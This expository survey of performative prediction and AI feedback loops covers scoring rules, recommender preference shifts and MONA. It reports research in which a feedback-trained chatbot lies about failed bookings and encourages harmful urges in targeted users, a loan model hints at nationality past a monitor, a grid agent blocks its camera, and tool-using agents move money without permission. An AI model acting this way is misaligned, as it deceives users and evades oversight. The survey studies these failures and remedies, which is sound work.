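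Suppose the probability of a bank run is R(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, where p is the published forecast. A forecast of 0 gives a probability of 0.2, and a forecast of 1 gives 0.7. Only a forecast of 0.4 matches the probability it produces, since 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. A forecaster who overlooked the effect of publication would publish 0.2, which would raise the probability to 0.3. Publishing 0.3 would make it 0.35, and publishing 0.35 would make it 0.375, so the gap to 0.4 halves each time. With a self-negating response such as R(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p, the same procedure alternates between forecasts that are too high and too low (0.8, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5) and settles near 0.53.

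If the probability of an event does not vary continuously with the forecast, there may be no accurate forecast. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the event is certain if the forecast is below one half and impossible otherwise. Every forecast is therefore wrong, and a forecaster who keeps updating to match the last outcome alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

The 1954 argument is only a partial answer to Morgenstern. It proves that at least one public forecast is correct, but there may be several, with very different consequences for the depositors. It also doesn't show whether a forecaster who wants a good score would publish a correct forecast.

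### Retraining on data that the model has changed

A modern prediction system makes a separate forecast for each of many people, from a model with adjustable parameters θ. Perdomo and colleagues describe its influence with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of people's features and outcomes once model θ is in use. Ordinary machine learning assumes that this distribution stays the same whichever model is chosen. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss, or error, on a data point z, its performative risk is the average loss on the data that its own use produces:

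PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the data its own deployment produces. When people don't react to the model, the two definitions are equivalent.

The stable and optimal values of a model's parameter θ differ in an example that Perdomo and colleagues describe with a biased coin, and that also fits the news page. The model forecasts whether a reader will click on a sports story. It gives sports fans a probability of 0.5 + θ and everyone else 0.5 − θ, and the page promotes sports to readers with high forecasts. As a result, fans click with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ and others with probability 0.3 − 0.2θ. The stable value of θ is 0.25, where the model forecasts 75 percent for fans and 75 percent of them click. The optimal value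 is 1/3, where the model forecasts 83 percent for fans and 77 percent of them click.

To see how an inaccurate forecast can score better, let q be the true probability of an event and p the forecast. The expected squared error is

q(1 − q) + (q − p)².

The first part measures how unpredictable the event is even to someone who knows q, and it is largest at q = 0.5. The second part measures inaccuracy. When the model exaggerates, it pushes fans further towards clicking and everyone else further away, which makes both groups easier to predict. The expected error falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833 because the first part shrinks by more than the second grows.

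Companies commonly deal with changing data by retraining. They deploy a model, collect the data that follow, fit a new model and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this converges to a single stable model under three conditions. The loss must be strongly convex with constant γ, so that it curves upward at least that sharply away from its minimum. Its gradient must change smoothly, at a rate of at most β, as the parameters or the data change. Finally, the data must not respond too strongly to the model. Their sensitivity ε is the most that the distribution can shift per unit of change in θ, where the shift is the average distance one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other. Retraining converges if

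ε < γ/β,

and each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For the bank-run forecast with squared error, γ and β are both 2 and ε is 0.5, which is why the gap to 0.4 halved each time.

Retraining may not converge if any of the conditions fails. For instance, if the loss is linear in θ, the best θ for any data lies at one end of the permitted range. Perdomo and colleagues construct a case with such a loss in which retraining alternates between the two ends forever, however weakly the data depend on θ.

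If the loss is strongly convex and changes by at most L per unit of change in the data, every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one. When a model has little influence on the data, a firm therefore gains little by seeking an optimal model instead of a stable one. A firm can also check whether its current model is stable by training a new one on data it already has and seeing whether the new one does better. This test doesn't work for optimality, because the data don't show how people would behave under a model that nobody has deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since the data collected under a stable model give the firm no reason to change it.

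A stable model can be harmful, as a hypothetical medical example shows. A hospital has always given an aggressive treatment to two equally large groups of cancer patients. With treatment, 80 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second live for two years. A model learns these rates from the records. Seeing the poor forecast for the second group, the doctors stop treating those patients to spare them the side effects, and their two-year survival rate falls to 20 percent.

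One common test of a medical model measures how often a randomly chosen survivor had a higher survival forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. The model's score on this test rises from 0.71 to 0.80 after the doctors change their practice. Comparing forecasts with actual survival rates would reveal the problem at first, because the model still forecasts 40 percent survival for the second group when only 20 percent now survive. After one round of retraining, the model correctly forecasts 80 percent for the first group and 20 percent for the second, which gives the doctors more reason than before to withhold the treatment.

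### Learning and steering

Suppose a firm currently uses model φ and is considering model θ. Write Risk(θ, D) for the average loss of θ on data from D. The performative risk of the new model then splits into two terms:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

Learning means reducing the first term, which is the loss the new model would have on people as they are now. Steering means making the term in brackets negative, so that people's reactions to the new model lower its loss.

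In the sports example, moving from the stable model (θ = 0.25) to the optimal one (θ = 1/3) worsens the learning term from 0.1875 to 0.1944, but the steering term of −0.0111 more than offsets this. A firm that tested both models on existing records would keep the stable one, but if it tried them on separate groups of live readers, it could find that the exaggerating model scores better, even if no one had looked for a way to influence readers.

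Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that the equation is true by definition. Its terms depend on the starting point, and if φ and θ are the same model, the steering term is zero. A platform that has shaped its users for ten years can therefore appear to merely predict them well, because the comparison starts with people it has already changed. Measuring the whole effect would require comparing them with people who had been exposed to a different model instead.

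How much steering matters also depends on what the loss measures. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) contrasts squared error, which rewards accuracy, with the loss 1 − y, where y is 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one. The second loss does not include the forecast, so it rewards only steering outcomes towards 1, which may be exactly what the designer wants. School districts in the United States, for example, use early-warning systems to find pupils who may not graduate so that they can help them. If the help works, the pupils graduate and a correct warning looks like a mistake.

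When a system's forecasts affect outcomes, scoring it on accuracy can work against its purpose. Suppose a district helps every pupil whose forecast risk of dropping out is at least 60 percent, and help would cut one pupil's risk from 70 percent to 20. A forecast of 70 percent brings help and has an expected squared error of 0.41. A forecast of 59 percent brings no help and has an expected squared error of only 0.22. A forecaster that accounted for its own effect and minimized only its expected error would therefore forecast just under 60 percent, leaving the pupil without help.

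Kim and Perdomo propose modelling how outcomes depend on the decision as well as on the person. With a good enough model, a school district can then choose to optimize accuracy, graduation or some mixture without retraining. They restrict the method to cases where a decision changes a person's outcome but not the person's features. This allows features such as a pupil's test scores from earlier years, but excludes cases where loan applicants open or close credit lines to get a better rating.

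To learn such a model, Kim and Perdomo assume records of randomly assigned decisions. Ordinary records are often less informative, because if a system always gives the same forecast to people with the same features, there is no direct way to separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of the features. A district may have thousands of these records and still not know whether its warnings have any effect.

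### What a score rewards when the forecast matters

Forecasting contests and the training of prediction models rely on proper scoring rules, which give a forecaster the best expected score for reporting the probability it believes. For example, if the chance of rain is 30 percent whatever anyone publishes, reporting 0.3 gives the lowest expected squared error. This guarantee fails when publishing the forecast changes the probability. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) presents a model in which proper scores can reward experts for manipulating the world through their forecasts.

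Suppose that the response to a bank-run forecast has three fixed points, at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. All three forecasts are accurate, because the probability of a run after publication equals the published number. Their inaccuracy is zero, so only q(1 − q) remains:

| Published forecast | Probability of a run afterwards | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

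A forecaster that maximizes its score will avoid 0.5 but be indifferent between a 10 percent and a 90 percent chance of a run, even though the difference matters to depositors. If the lowest fixed point were 0.15 instead of 0.1, the expected error there would be 0.13, and the forecaster would choose the forecast that makes a run almost certain. Checking the forecaster's accuracy afterwards would not reveal this problem.

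Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, note that when an event has two possible outcomes, the best-scoring fixed point under any proper scoring rule is always the highest or the lowest one. This is because the expected reward for an honest forecast is a convex function of the probability, so it is greatest at one end of the range.

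The table also makes the forecaster look too good, because it includes only accurate forecasts. With the earlier response R(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, the expected squared error of publishing p is 0.2 + 0.1p. The only accurate forecast, 0.4, has an expected error of 0.24, while a forecast of 0 has an expected error of 0.20. The forecaster therefore scores best by saying a run is impossible, when its actual probability is 20 percent. Depositors might even prefer this false forecast, since it makes a run less likely.

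They would not welcome the result in Oesterheld and colleagues' own bank-run example, where the probability after a forecast of p is

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, but none of them has the lowest expected squared error. Announcing a run as certain makes it 94.6 percent likely, which gives an expected error of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the accurate forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9. The forecaster therefore scores better by causing a run and overstating its probability.

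Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions about how the responses vary, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, except possibly when it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. They also simulated random linear responses with five possible outcomes. In the 948 runs that finished, the straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting distribution averaged 0.10. Greater influence generally meant greater inaccuracy, though the correlation was a modest 0.31. These were toy responses, so the figures don't indicate how inaccurate a real forecaster would be.

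Changing the scoring rule only partly solves the problem. For events with two outcomes, and a known limit on how strongly the outcome responds to the forecast, some proper rule keeps the forecast that maximizes expected score arbitrarily close to accurate. But such a rule can make the stakes very uneven, so that an expert might have millions of dollars riding on precision near a probability of two thirds and only a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. Even a rule that guaranteed accuracy would leave the forecaster with a preference among fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore also consider training methods that treat the outcome distribution as given at each step. These methods lead to fixed points without searching for the most rewarding one, and the starting point helps determine which one they reach.

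Another approach is to ask for conditional forecasts, such as a pupil's risk of dropping out with and without help. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that a correct forecast is always well defined if it is conditional on information that separates the forecast from the outcome. In the school example, that information is whether the pupil gets help, provided the forecast doesn't affect the pupil in any other way. But the paper also proves that the usual proper scores still fail to elicit the correct forecasts.

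For example, a pupil's risk might be 90 percent without help and 50 percent with it. Honest forecasts then have an expected squared error of 0.25 if the pupil gets help and 0.09 if not. The forecaster can get the lower error by falsely reporting that help makes no difference, which can persuade the district not to provide it. Nobody tests the false forecast, because it is about the risk with help and the pupil never gets help.

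*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) avoids this by scoring forecasters against one another in a zero-sum contest. Each forecaster gains only what its rivals lose, so it gains nothing from an action whose result is easier for all of them to predict. In toy experiments, this improved accuracy and could remove manipulative behaviour that a model had already learned. The method addresses influence on a decision-maker's choice of action, which is narrower than the influence of a published forecast on thousands of depositors.

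### How much power a predictor has

Steering is worth little to a forecaster whom nobody heeds. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure a firm's influence by how much it could change the people who use its service. Take a population U and a set F of actions open to the firm. For each person u, let z(u) be their current data and z_f(u) the data they would have if the firm took action f. The firm's performative power is

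P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where the sum runs over everyone in U. In words, it is the largest average change in people's data that any of the available actions could bring about. An investigator has to choose the population, the actions and the measure of distance, and a firm may have great power over what people watch but hardly any over what they buy.

Performative power limits what the firm can gain by steering. Let θ_L be a model trained only on existing data and θ_O the performatively optimal one. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of change in a person's data, then

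PR(θ_L) − PR(θ_O) ≤ 4LP.

If L is 1 and no available action could change people's data by more than 0.01 on average, steering can lower the average loss by at most 0.04. If P = 0, the firm can only learn. Hardt and colleagues compare such a firm to a price-taker, a seller too small to affect the market price. The bound is only an upper limit, so a firm with a lot of power may still gain little from steering.

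In a simple market model, people change their features to get a favourable decision, such as acceptance by a service. A monopolist has the most power to cause these changes, especially if it can tailor decisions to individuals, while competition between two firms offering perfect substitutes can reduce each firm's power to zero. In one version, a monopolist that trains on existing data accepts everyone who is more likely than not to be a good customer. A monopolist that anticipates people's reactions raises the threshold by exactly the amount that people are willing to spend on qualifying. This improves its predictions, but some people then spend as much on getting in as the service is worth to them.

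The effect of any one action gives a lower bound on performative power, so the bound can be measured without trying every action. Hardt and colleagues took their bound from a study of search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam, who used the cutoff in advertisers' ranking scores to estimate the effect of appearing first instead of second. Appearing first added 0.0048 clicks per impression. The average rate in second position was 0.02326, so moving from second to first raised clicks by about 21 percent.

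Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, experimented on ordinary search results without the search engines' cooperation, using a browser extension that could alter each results page before the user saw it, with a delay of about 40 milliseconds. For each new search, the extension randomly left the page unchanged, swapped two results, or hid advertisements or shopping boxes. Between September 2023 and January 2024 it recorded 56,971 clicks by 85 people, of which 45,625 remained after the researchers removed unreliable records and each person's first four days.

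| Change to the Google results page | Loss of clicks for the result that Google ranked first |
|---|---|
| Moved down one place | 44 percent (from 43 to 24 percent of clicks) |
| Moved down two places | More than half |
| Moved down one place, with advertisements and shopping boxes added above or beside it | 66 percent |

The last figure comes from the 3.2 percent of clicks on pages where a shopping box would normally appear, and it bears on a long antitrust case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own comparison-shopping service in search results. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues estimate how such placement could affect a rival site that gets 80 percent of its referrals from Google, 70 percent of those while it ranks first or second. Assuming a somewhat smaller effect for second place, they calculate that Google could redirect about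 30 percent of the site's traffic. The researchers had approached participants personally, so the exact percentages may not hold for search users in general, but the Commission had found an effect of similar size for a two-place shift in the United Kingdom.

The top result got the most clicks on average under every order the extension tried. A search engine that judged its ranking by clicks could therefore have found support for several different rankings, each close to stable. Clicks also reflected what people were looking for. The result Google ranked first drew more clicks in the top position than the others did when placed there, so Google's order was still informative.

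Even the order-only ranker has this kind of power, because a headline gets more clicks at the top of the page. It can change which headline a reader clicks this morning without changing the reader's tastes. The browser experiment measured this immediate influence and relied on the assumption that rearranging a page would not affect how the same person behaved in later searches. The taste-shaping ranker's influence consists of such lasting effects, and measuring them would require keeping different groups of readers on different front pages for months.

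## When a learning system uses the influence it has

Whether a ranker learns to use its influence over readers' tastes depends on what the publisher does with the results of such a months-long experiment. Recording the results only measures the rankers, but keeping whichever ranker ends up with the most clicks also rewards rankers for changing readers' tastes.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when a learning algorithm exploits its influence over its own data. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own incoming data. A recommender can cause it by changing what its users like or by driving some users away.

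### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

In Krueger and colleagues' terms, an incentive for some behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the score. It is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

Suppose the news page's ranker trains each night on that day's clicks. It has an incentive to cultivate a taste for celebrity stories, because readers with that taste click more in April. The incentive stays hidden as long as nothing in the training connects January's pages with April's clicks. Even if the incentive is revealed, the ranker may not pursue it, because the effect is hard to learn or there are easier ways to get clicks. The steering term in the performative risk can show that an incentive is present,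 but not whether a given learner will find it.

When a learner does not pursue an incentive, an observer cannot tell from its behavior whether the incentive is hidden from the learner or just not yet discovered. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two tests simple enough that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it.

### A forecast and a game

In the first test, a learner forecasts two random numbers that average zero. Its loss is the squared error, so the best forecast of each is 0. But if the forecast for one number exceeds 0.5, the other number has no variance at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, forecasting 0 for each gives a total expected error of 2. Raising one forecast to just above 0.5 increases its own error from 1 to 1.25 but removes the other error from the next step on, so the total falls to 1.25. A learner fails the test if it makes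 this worse forecast to get an easier task later.

In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. In this game, defecting always gives a higher immediate reward than cooperating, but mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting raises the current round's reward by 1/2 and lowers the next round's by 1. The discount factor, the weight on future rewards, is set to zero, so the agent should maximize only the current round's reward and therefore defect. Cooperation counts as failure because it means the agent is giving up reward now to improve its later situation.

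Plain learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often failed, although nobody had changed the loss or the rewards.

One reason is that the outer loop, which does the copying, can compare results over a longer period than the learners inside it can. To isolate this effect, the researchers replaced the copying with an outer loop that maximized total reward over the last T rounds. Cooperation then emerged only when T was greater than 1.

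But population-based training also failed with an interval of one round. Krueger and colleagues suggest it picked up a correlation between an agent's policy and its situation. An agent that has been cooperating probably cooperated last round too, so it scores 0, while an agent that has been defecting scores −1/2. Copying the higher scorer can therefore spread cooperation even if each comparison covers only one round.

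The same correlation can mislead a learner that has no outer loop. The simplest form of Q-learning keeps an average of the rewards that followed each action and usually takes the action with the higher average. With a zero discount and a random move in 10 percent of rounds, a Q-learning agent cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs. If both previous moves were equally common, defection would average 0 and cooperation −1/2, and the agent would defect. But an agent that starts to favour defection defects many times in a row and gets −1/2 in nearly every round after the first. This lowers the average for defection until it is no higher than the average for cooperation.

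Of 30 Q-learning runs, 10 failed, and some failures persisted for 50,000 rounds. The failures occurred only when the researchers started the agent in the cooperative state with an invented memory of a bad result from defecting. Without this setup, it always learned to defect. A zero discount therefore does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but these runs are weak evidence about how often it fails under ordinary conditions.

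### The time span of the outer loop

An A/B test, in which a company shows two versions of a product to different users and keeps the better one, is also an outer loop. Suppose ranker A gets 100 clicks a day. Ranker B shows more celebrity stories and gets 95 clicks a day at the start of January, rising steadily to 110 by the end of March. A one-day test in January selects A. A test of total clicks over the three months selects B, which averages 102.5 a day. This can happen even if neither ranker plans ahead and both are trained each night on only that day's clicks.

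The optimizer's effective reach, the part of its influence that selection can exploit, thus depends on the longest time span over which any selection loop scores results. These loops include the choice of which model to release and a manager's decision about which team's ranker to keep.

Shortening the test is not enough if the rankers have already influenced the readers. If each ranker has kept the same readers since January, a one-day test at the end of March also selects B, because B has shaped its readers' tastes by then. The same problem appeared in the prisoner's dilemma with an interval of one round.

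Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, separates learners from the situations they created. It runs N learners in N copies of the environment and moves every learner to the next copy at each step. On the news page, the two rankers would exchange readers every morning, so B's work on a reader's tastes would raise A's clicks the next day. In both tests, swapping reduced the failures to nearly the level of plain learners. The main exception was population-based training with 10 learners and an interval of one round, where agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

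Context swapping did not work in a simulated news recommender, which is closer to the systems that motivated the research. The simulation had ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user a type of article increased their interest in it, and users became more or less likely to return depending on how much the top article interested them. A small neural network learned to predict clicks in 20 runs with population-based training and 20 without.

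With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. Only learners above 60 percent accuracy showed this effect. At low accuracy, population-based training caused less change than plain training, which suggests a learner must be fairly good at its task before selection can find the extra gain. Users also changed under plain training because the researchers had built that into the simulation, so hiding an incentive does not prevent the change.

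Swapping did not significantly affect how fast or how far the users changed under population-based training, and it hampered learning under plain training. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the copies becoming different from one another. Once one copy has mostly sports fans and another mostly readers of political news, the best recommendation differs between them, and a learner that moves between copies at every step keeps getting a different audience.

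### Recommenders that plan ahead

In some recommenders, the incentive appears without an outer loop because their designers train them on long-term engagement. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared such a recommender with a myopic one, which maximizes only immediate engagement. Some preferences made the simulated users' choices more predictable, so shifting users towards those preferences made high engagement easier to get.

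The researchers scored the items users chose against the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. They also trained a recommender whose objective included all three scores, which penalized it for moving users away from the last two sets of preferences.

| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by preferences under random recommendations |
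|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender produced the most engagement, by recommending items that users would originally have slightly disliked. The myopic recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, but less. The penalty cut the long-term recommender's engagement by 30 percent, to below the myopic recommender's level. The penalized recommender's high scores in the last two columns are less informative because it was trained on those measures.

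Unlike hiding the incentive, a penalty of this kind gives the recommender a reason to keep people's tastes near a baseline. Krueger and colleagues warn against preventing changes that come from, for example, a good argument. Carroll and colleagues also don't want a system that keeps preferences static, and they offer random recommendations only as a rough way to estimate how tastes would develop on their own.

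A recommender can also give up clicks early to get more later. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated sequences of 30 political articles from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. In the simulation, seeing articles from the opposing side makes partisan users more likely to click on their own side's articles. With left-wing users, a Q-learning recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence inferring their views. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, for the second quarter, and left-wing articles for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and showed centrists what they already liked.

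A much simpler policy earned similar rewards by recommending at random for the first third of the sequence and then sticking with whichever source had done best. Yet the Q-learning recommender learned to polarize users each time the researchers retrained it. A learner may therefore settle on manipulation even if it gains little over a harmless policy.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also give a test for whether a recommender exploits its influence. It does if, in some situation, its recommendation differs from the one the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences. An engineer can run this comparison in a simulator by switching the effect off. Nobody can switch it off for real readers, so the test then requires a model of how their tastes change.

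In both simulations, the researchers wrote the rules for how users change. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice. Kasirzadeh and Evans call their simulation highly abstracted, though they report that Facebook and other large platforms had begun using reinforcement learning for recommendations.

### Learning from the user's approval

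A chatbot's influence on a person can raise its score within moments rather than months, because that person may also be the one who scores it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on approval and disapproval from simulated users in conversations of one or two turns. The model had already been safety-trained and at first behaved well in nearly every setting, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

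In one setting, a travel-booking tool failed and the user could not see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to raise doubts about whether the trip was wise. In another, users talked about urges, such as to use drugs or commit violence, and the model learned to encourage those urges because the users rewarded it for doing so. This still happened when only 2 percent of users rewarded such answers. The model learned to recognize those users from hints about their character and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

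Two remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples reduced the harm only a little, even when they made up 75 percent of the training data. It also improved the model's results on standard safety tests, which made the remaining harm harder to notice. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task, the model stopped lying about successful bookings and talked users out of booking instead.

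Training on conversations of up to ten steps did not significantly increase harmful behaviour compared with training on one or two steps. Williams and colleagues attribute this to unstable training and expect longer horizons to matter more as methods improve. The short conversations still show that an optimizer does not need a long time span when it can influence its evaluator within a single reply.

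The researchers did not test real users, and they consider it unrealistic that users in their advice-giving setting act on the advice before rating the chatbot. As evidence from people, the researchers cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions.

### Feedback loops without training

The loops described so far change a model's parameters or choose between models. A language model can also improve its score by reading the results of its earlier attempts, while its parameters stay fixed. Pan (2026), in *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, a dissertation that includes experiments from 2024, calls the harmful form of this in-context reward hacking. It occurs when a proxy R and a harmful side effect S are both higher in the last state of the world, wₙ, than in the first, w₀:

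R(w₀) < R(wₙ) and S(w₀) < S(wₙ).

In one experiment, GPT-4 repeatedly rewrote tweets about 100 news stories to make them more engaging. After each attempt, GPT-3.5 judged whether the new tweet was more engaging than the previous one, and the winner became the starting point for the next attempt. Over eleven rounds, the tweets became both more engaging and more toxic. Telling GPT-4 to avoid toxicity reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. Among three Claude 3 models, the larger ones wrote tweets that were both more engaging and more toxic. Average toxicity was still about 0.1 or less on a scale from 0 to 1.

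In another experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used simulated tools to complete 144 tasks, and the simulator made some of the tools return errors. The models often found a way around the errors, but their violations of the user's constraints tended to become more severe with each error. For example, an agent that had too little money in one account to make a payment tried to take money from another account without permission. Each error led the agent to try actions it had not considered at first, so its reach grew during the task.

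The definition compares only the first and last states, so meeting it does not show that pursuing the proxy caused the harm. The causal link is clear in the bank example, because the unauthorized transfer was the means of paying. It is less certain for the tweets, since repeated rewriting might make them harsher even if nobody asked for engagement.

Pan also gives examples from deployment. A user of Microsoft's chatbot Sydney posted its hidden instructions on Twitter, and in a later conversation Sydney found the post through a search and became hostile to that user. This was a feedback loop, but there is no sign that Sydney was raising a score. Pan mentions in passing that feedback loops later caused misalignment in two production systems, the chatbot Grok and the coding agent Codex.

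### Shortening the horizon on purpose

If long time spans reveal incentives to manipulate, designers can try to train agents that gain nothing from the later results of their actions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose doing this without giving up on long tasks. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximize its immediate reward plus the discounted sum of later rewards:

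rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement, made in advance, of how useful the action will be:

rᵢ + approvalᵢ.

On the news page, an editor would judge whether each proposed front page was likely to leave readers better informed. The ranker would be rewarded according to that judgement and that morning's clicks, but not for any later clicks. It could still learn to run a useful series of articles over several weeks, provided the editor could see why each step was useful. In a causal influence diagram, which shows what an agent has reason to influence, this reward scheme removes the paths from the ranker's action to later rewards.

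The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which at least two steps are needed together to get the high reward. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in three environments:

- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that were easy to pass. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on high-quality tests that it had never seen.
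- A language model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided on them from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had made nationality a perfect predictor of the rewarded decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, which a monitor failed to catch. With MONA, nationality did not affect its decisions.
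- An agent in a small grid world had to push one block into a hole while a camera watched. With a long enough horizon, it learned to block the camera with one block and collect the reward twice. With MONA, it pushed in a single block.

The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decisions of a second, frozen model that read the summary. The agent learned to influence that model through the tone of the summary, and nationality affected the decisions again.

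MONA has drawbacks even when it works. An agent trained with it cannot learn a brilliant plan if the overseer does not foresee the plan's value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake. MONA also does not prevent hacks that need only one step, such as flattering a user or writing a program that contains the expected test answers, and the agent still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, for which they considered better monitoring sufficient.

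MONA also applies only to training. It would not stop a deployed model from rewriting its tweets in response to engagement figures, because nothing in that loop trains the model. If a developer trained twenty agents with MONA and released the one with the highest total reward over whole tasks, selecting that agent would add an outer loop with a long horizon, like the one that made Krueger and colleagues' short-sighted learners fail.

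A more immediate difficulty is finding an overseer whose approval is good enough. In the grid world, the agent did the intended task more consistently when the approval was accurate. With noisy approval, it needed a longer horizon to perform well, and longer horizons made it more likely to block the camera. A follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), used the original project's released data to confirm that reward hacking occurred in 91.5 percent of cases under ordinary training and in none under MONA with perfect approval. It then tested approval from trained models in small pilot runs. The best of these models also produced no hacking, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent under perfect approval.

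## Causal diagrams that show when an agent has reason to tamper

Designers can expect a more capable agent to leave a camera alone only if blocking it would gain the agent nothing, and they can't tell whether that is true by watching the current agent. Researchers therefore use a causal influence diagram to trace every route by which an agent's actions could raise its score.

### How to read a diagram

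The diagram has three kinds of node. Squares are the agent's decisions, diamonds are utilities, which the agent maximizes, and circles are chance nodes, which cover everything else. A solid arrow from one node to another means that the first can causally affect the second. A dotted arrow into a decision is an information link, showing that the agent knows the value of the node where the arrow starts when it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

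Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, use the example of a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The recommendation is the decision and the person's fitness is the utility. Physical activity also affects fitness, but the program can't observe it and relies on a step count from a fitness tracker:

- recommendation → fitness
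- activity → fitness
- activity → step count ⇢ recommendation

The program has reason to find out how active the person is, but no reason to try to change it, because no arrow leads from the recommendation to activity.

Influencing a variable X can be an instrumental goal, meaning a means to a higher score, only if X lies on a directed path from a decision to a utility. A directed path follows the arrows forwards, so the decision must be able to change X, and X must be able to change the utility.

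Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give an exact definition. Let U be the utility when the agent follows an optimal policy. Let U(X_d) be the utility if everything else about the agent's choice stays the same, but X takes the value it would have had under another decision d. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy,

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

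for some d, given what the agent observes.

For example, suppose the taste-shaping ranker chooses a three-month schedule in January and is scored on clicks per day in April. A celebrity schedule leads to 110 clicks and an ordinary one to 100, so the ranker chooses the celebrity schedule. If readers saw April's celebrity page with the tastes that the ordinary schedule would have left them, they would click only 95 times a day. The ranker's score depends on how its schedule changes readers' tastes, so the ranker has an instrumental control incentive on those tastes.

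*Agent Incentives* also proves that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility. Even with such a path, only some choices of numbers create the incentive, because an arrow means only that one variable can depend on another. For instance, if the reward function already gives every outcome the maximum reward, the agent gains nothing by changing it. A diagram can therefore rule out an instrumental goal, whatever the numbers, but cannot prove that one exists. It also doesn't show which of two incentives is stronger, or whether an agent is capable enough to act on either.

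Ruling out the goal does not rule out the effect. An agent may still change X as a side effect of pursuing something else.

### The news page as a diagram

On the news page, the ranker's choice is the decision and the midnight count is the utility. The clicks and the log's records lie between them. The diagram also needs a separate node for how accurately the log records real clicks. Without this node, the test could not distinguish earning clicks from forging them, since both change the records.

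| Ranker | Paths to the score | What it may have reason to influence |
|---|---|---|
| Order-only | order → clicks → records → count | Clicks |
| Taste-shaping | The same, and order → tastes → later clicks → records → count | Clicks and tastes |
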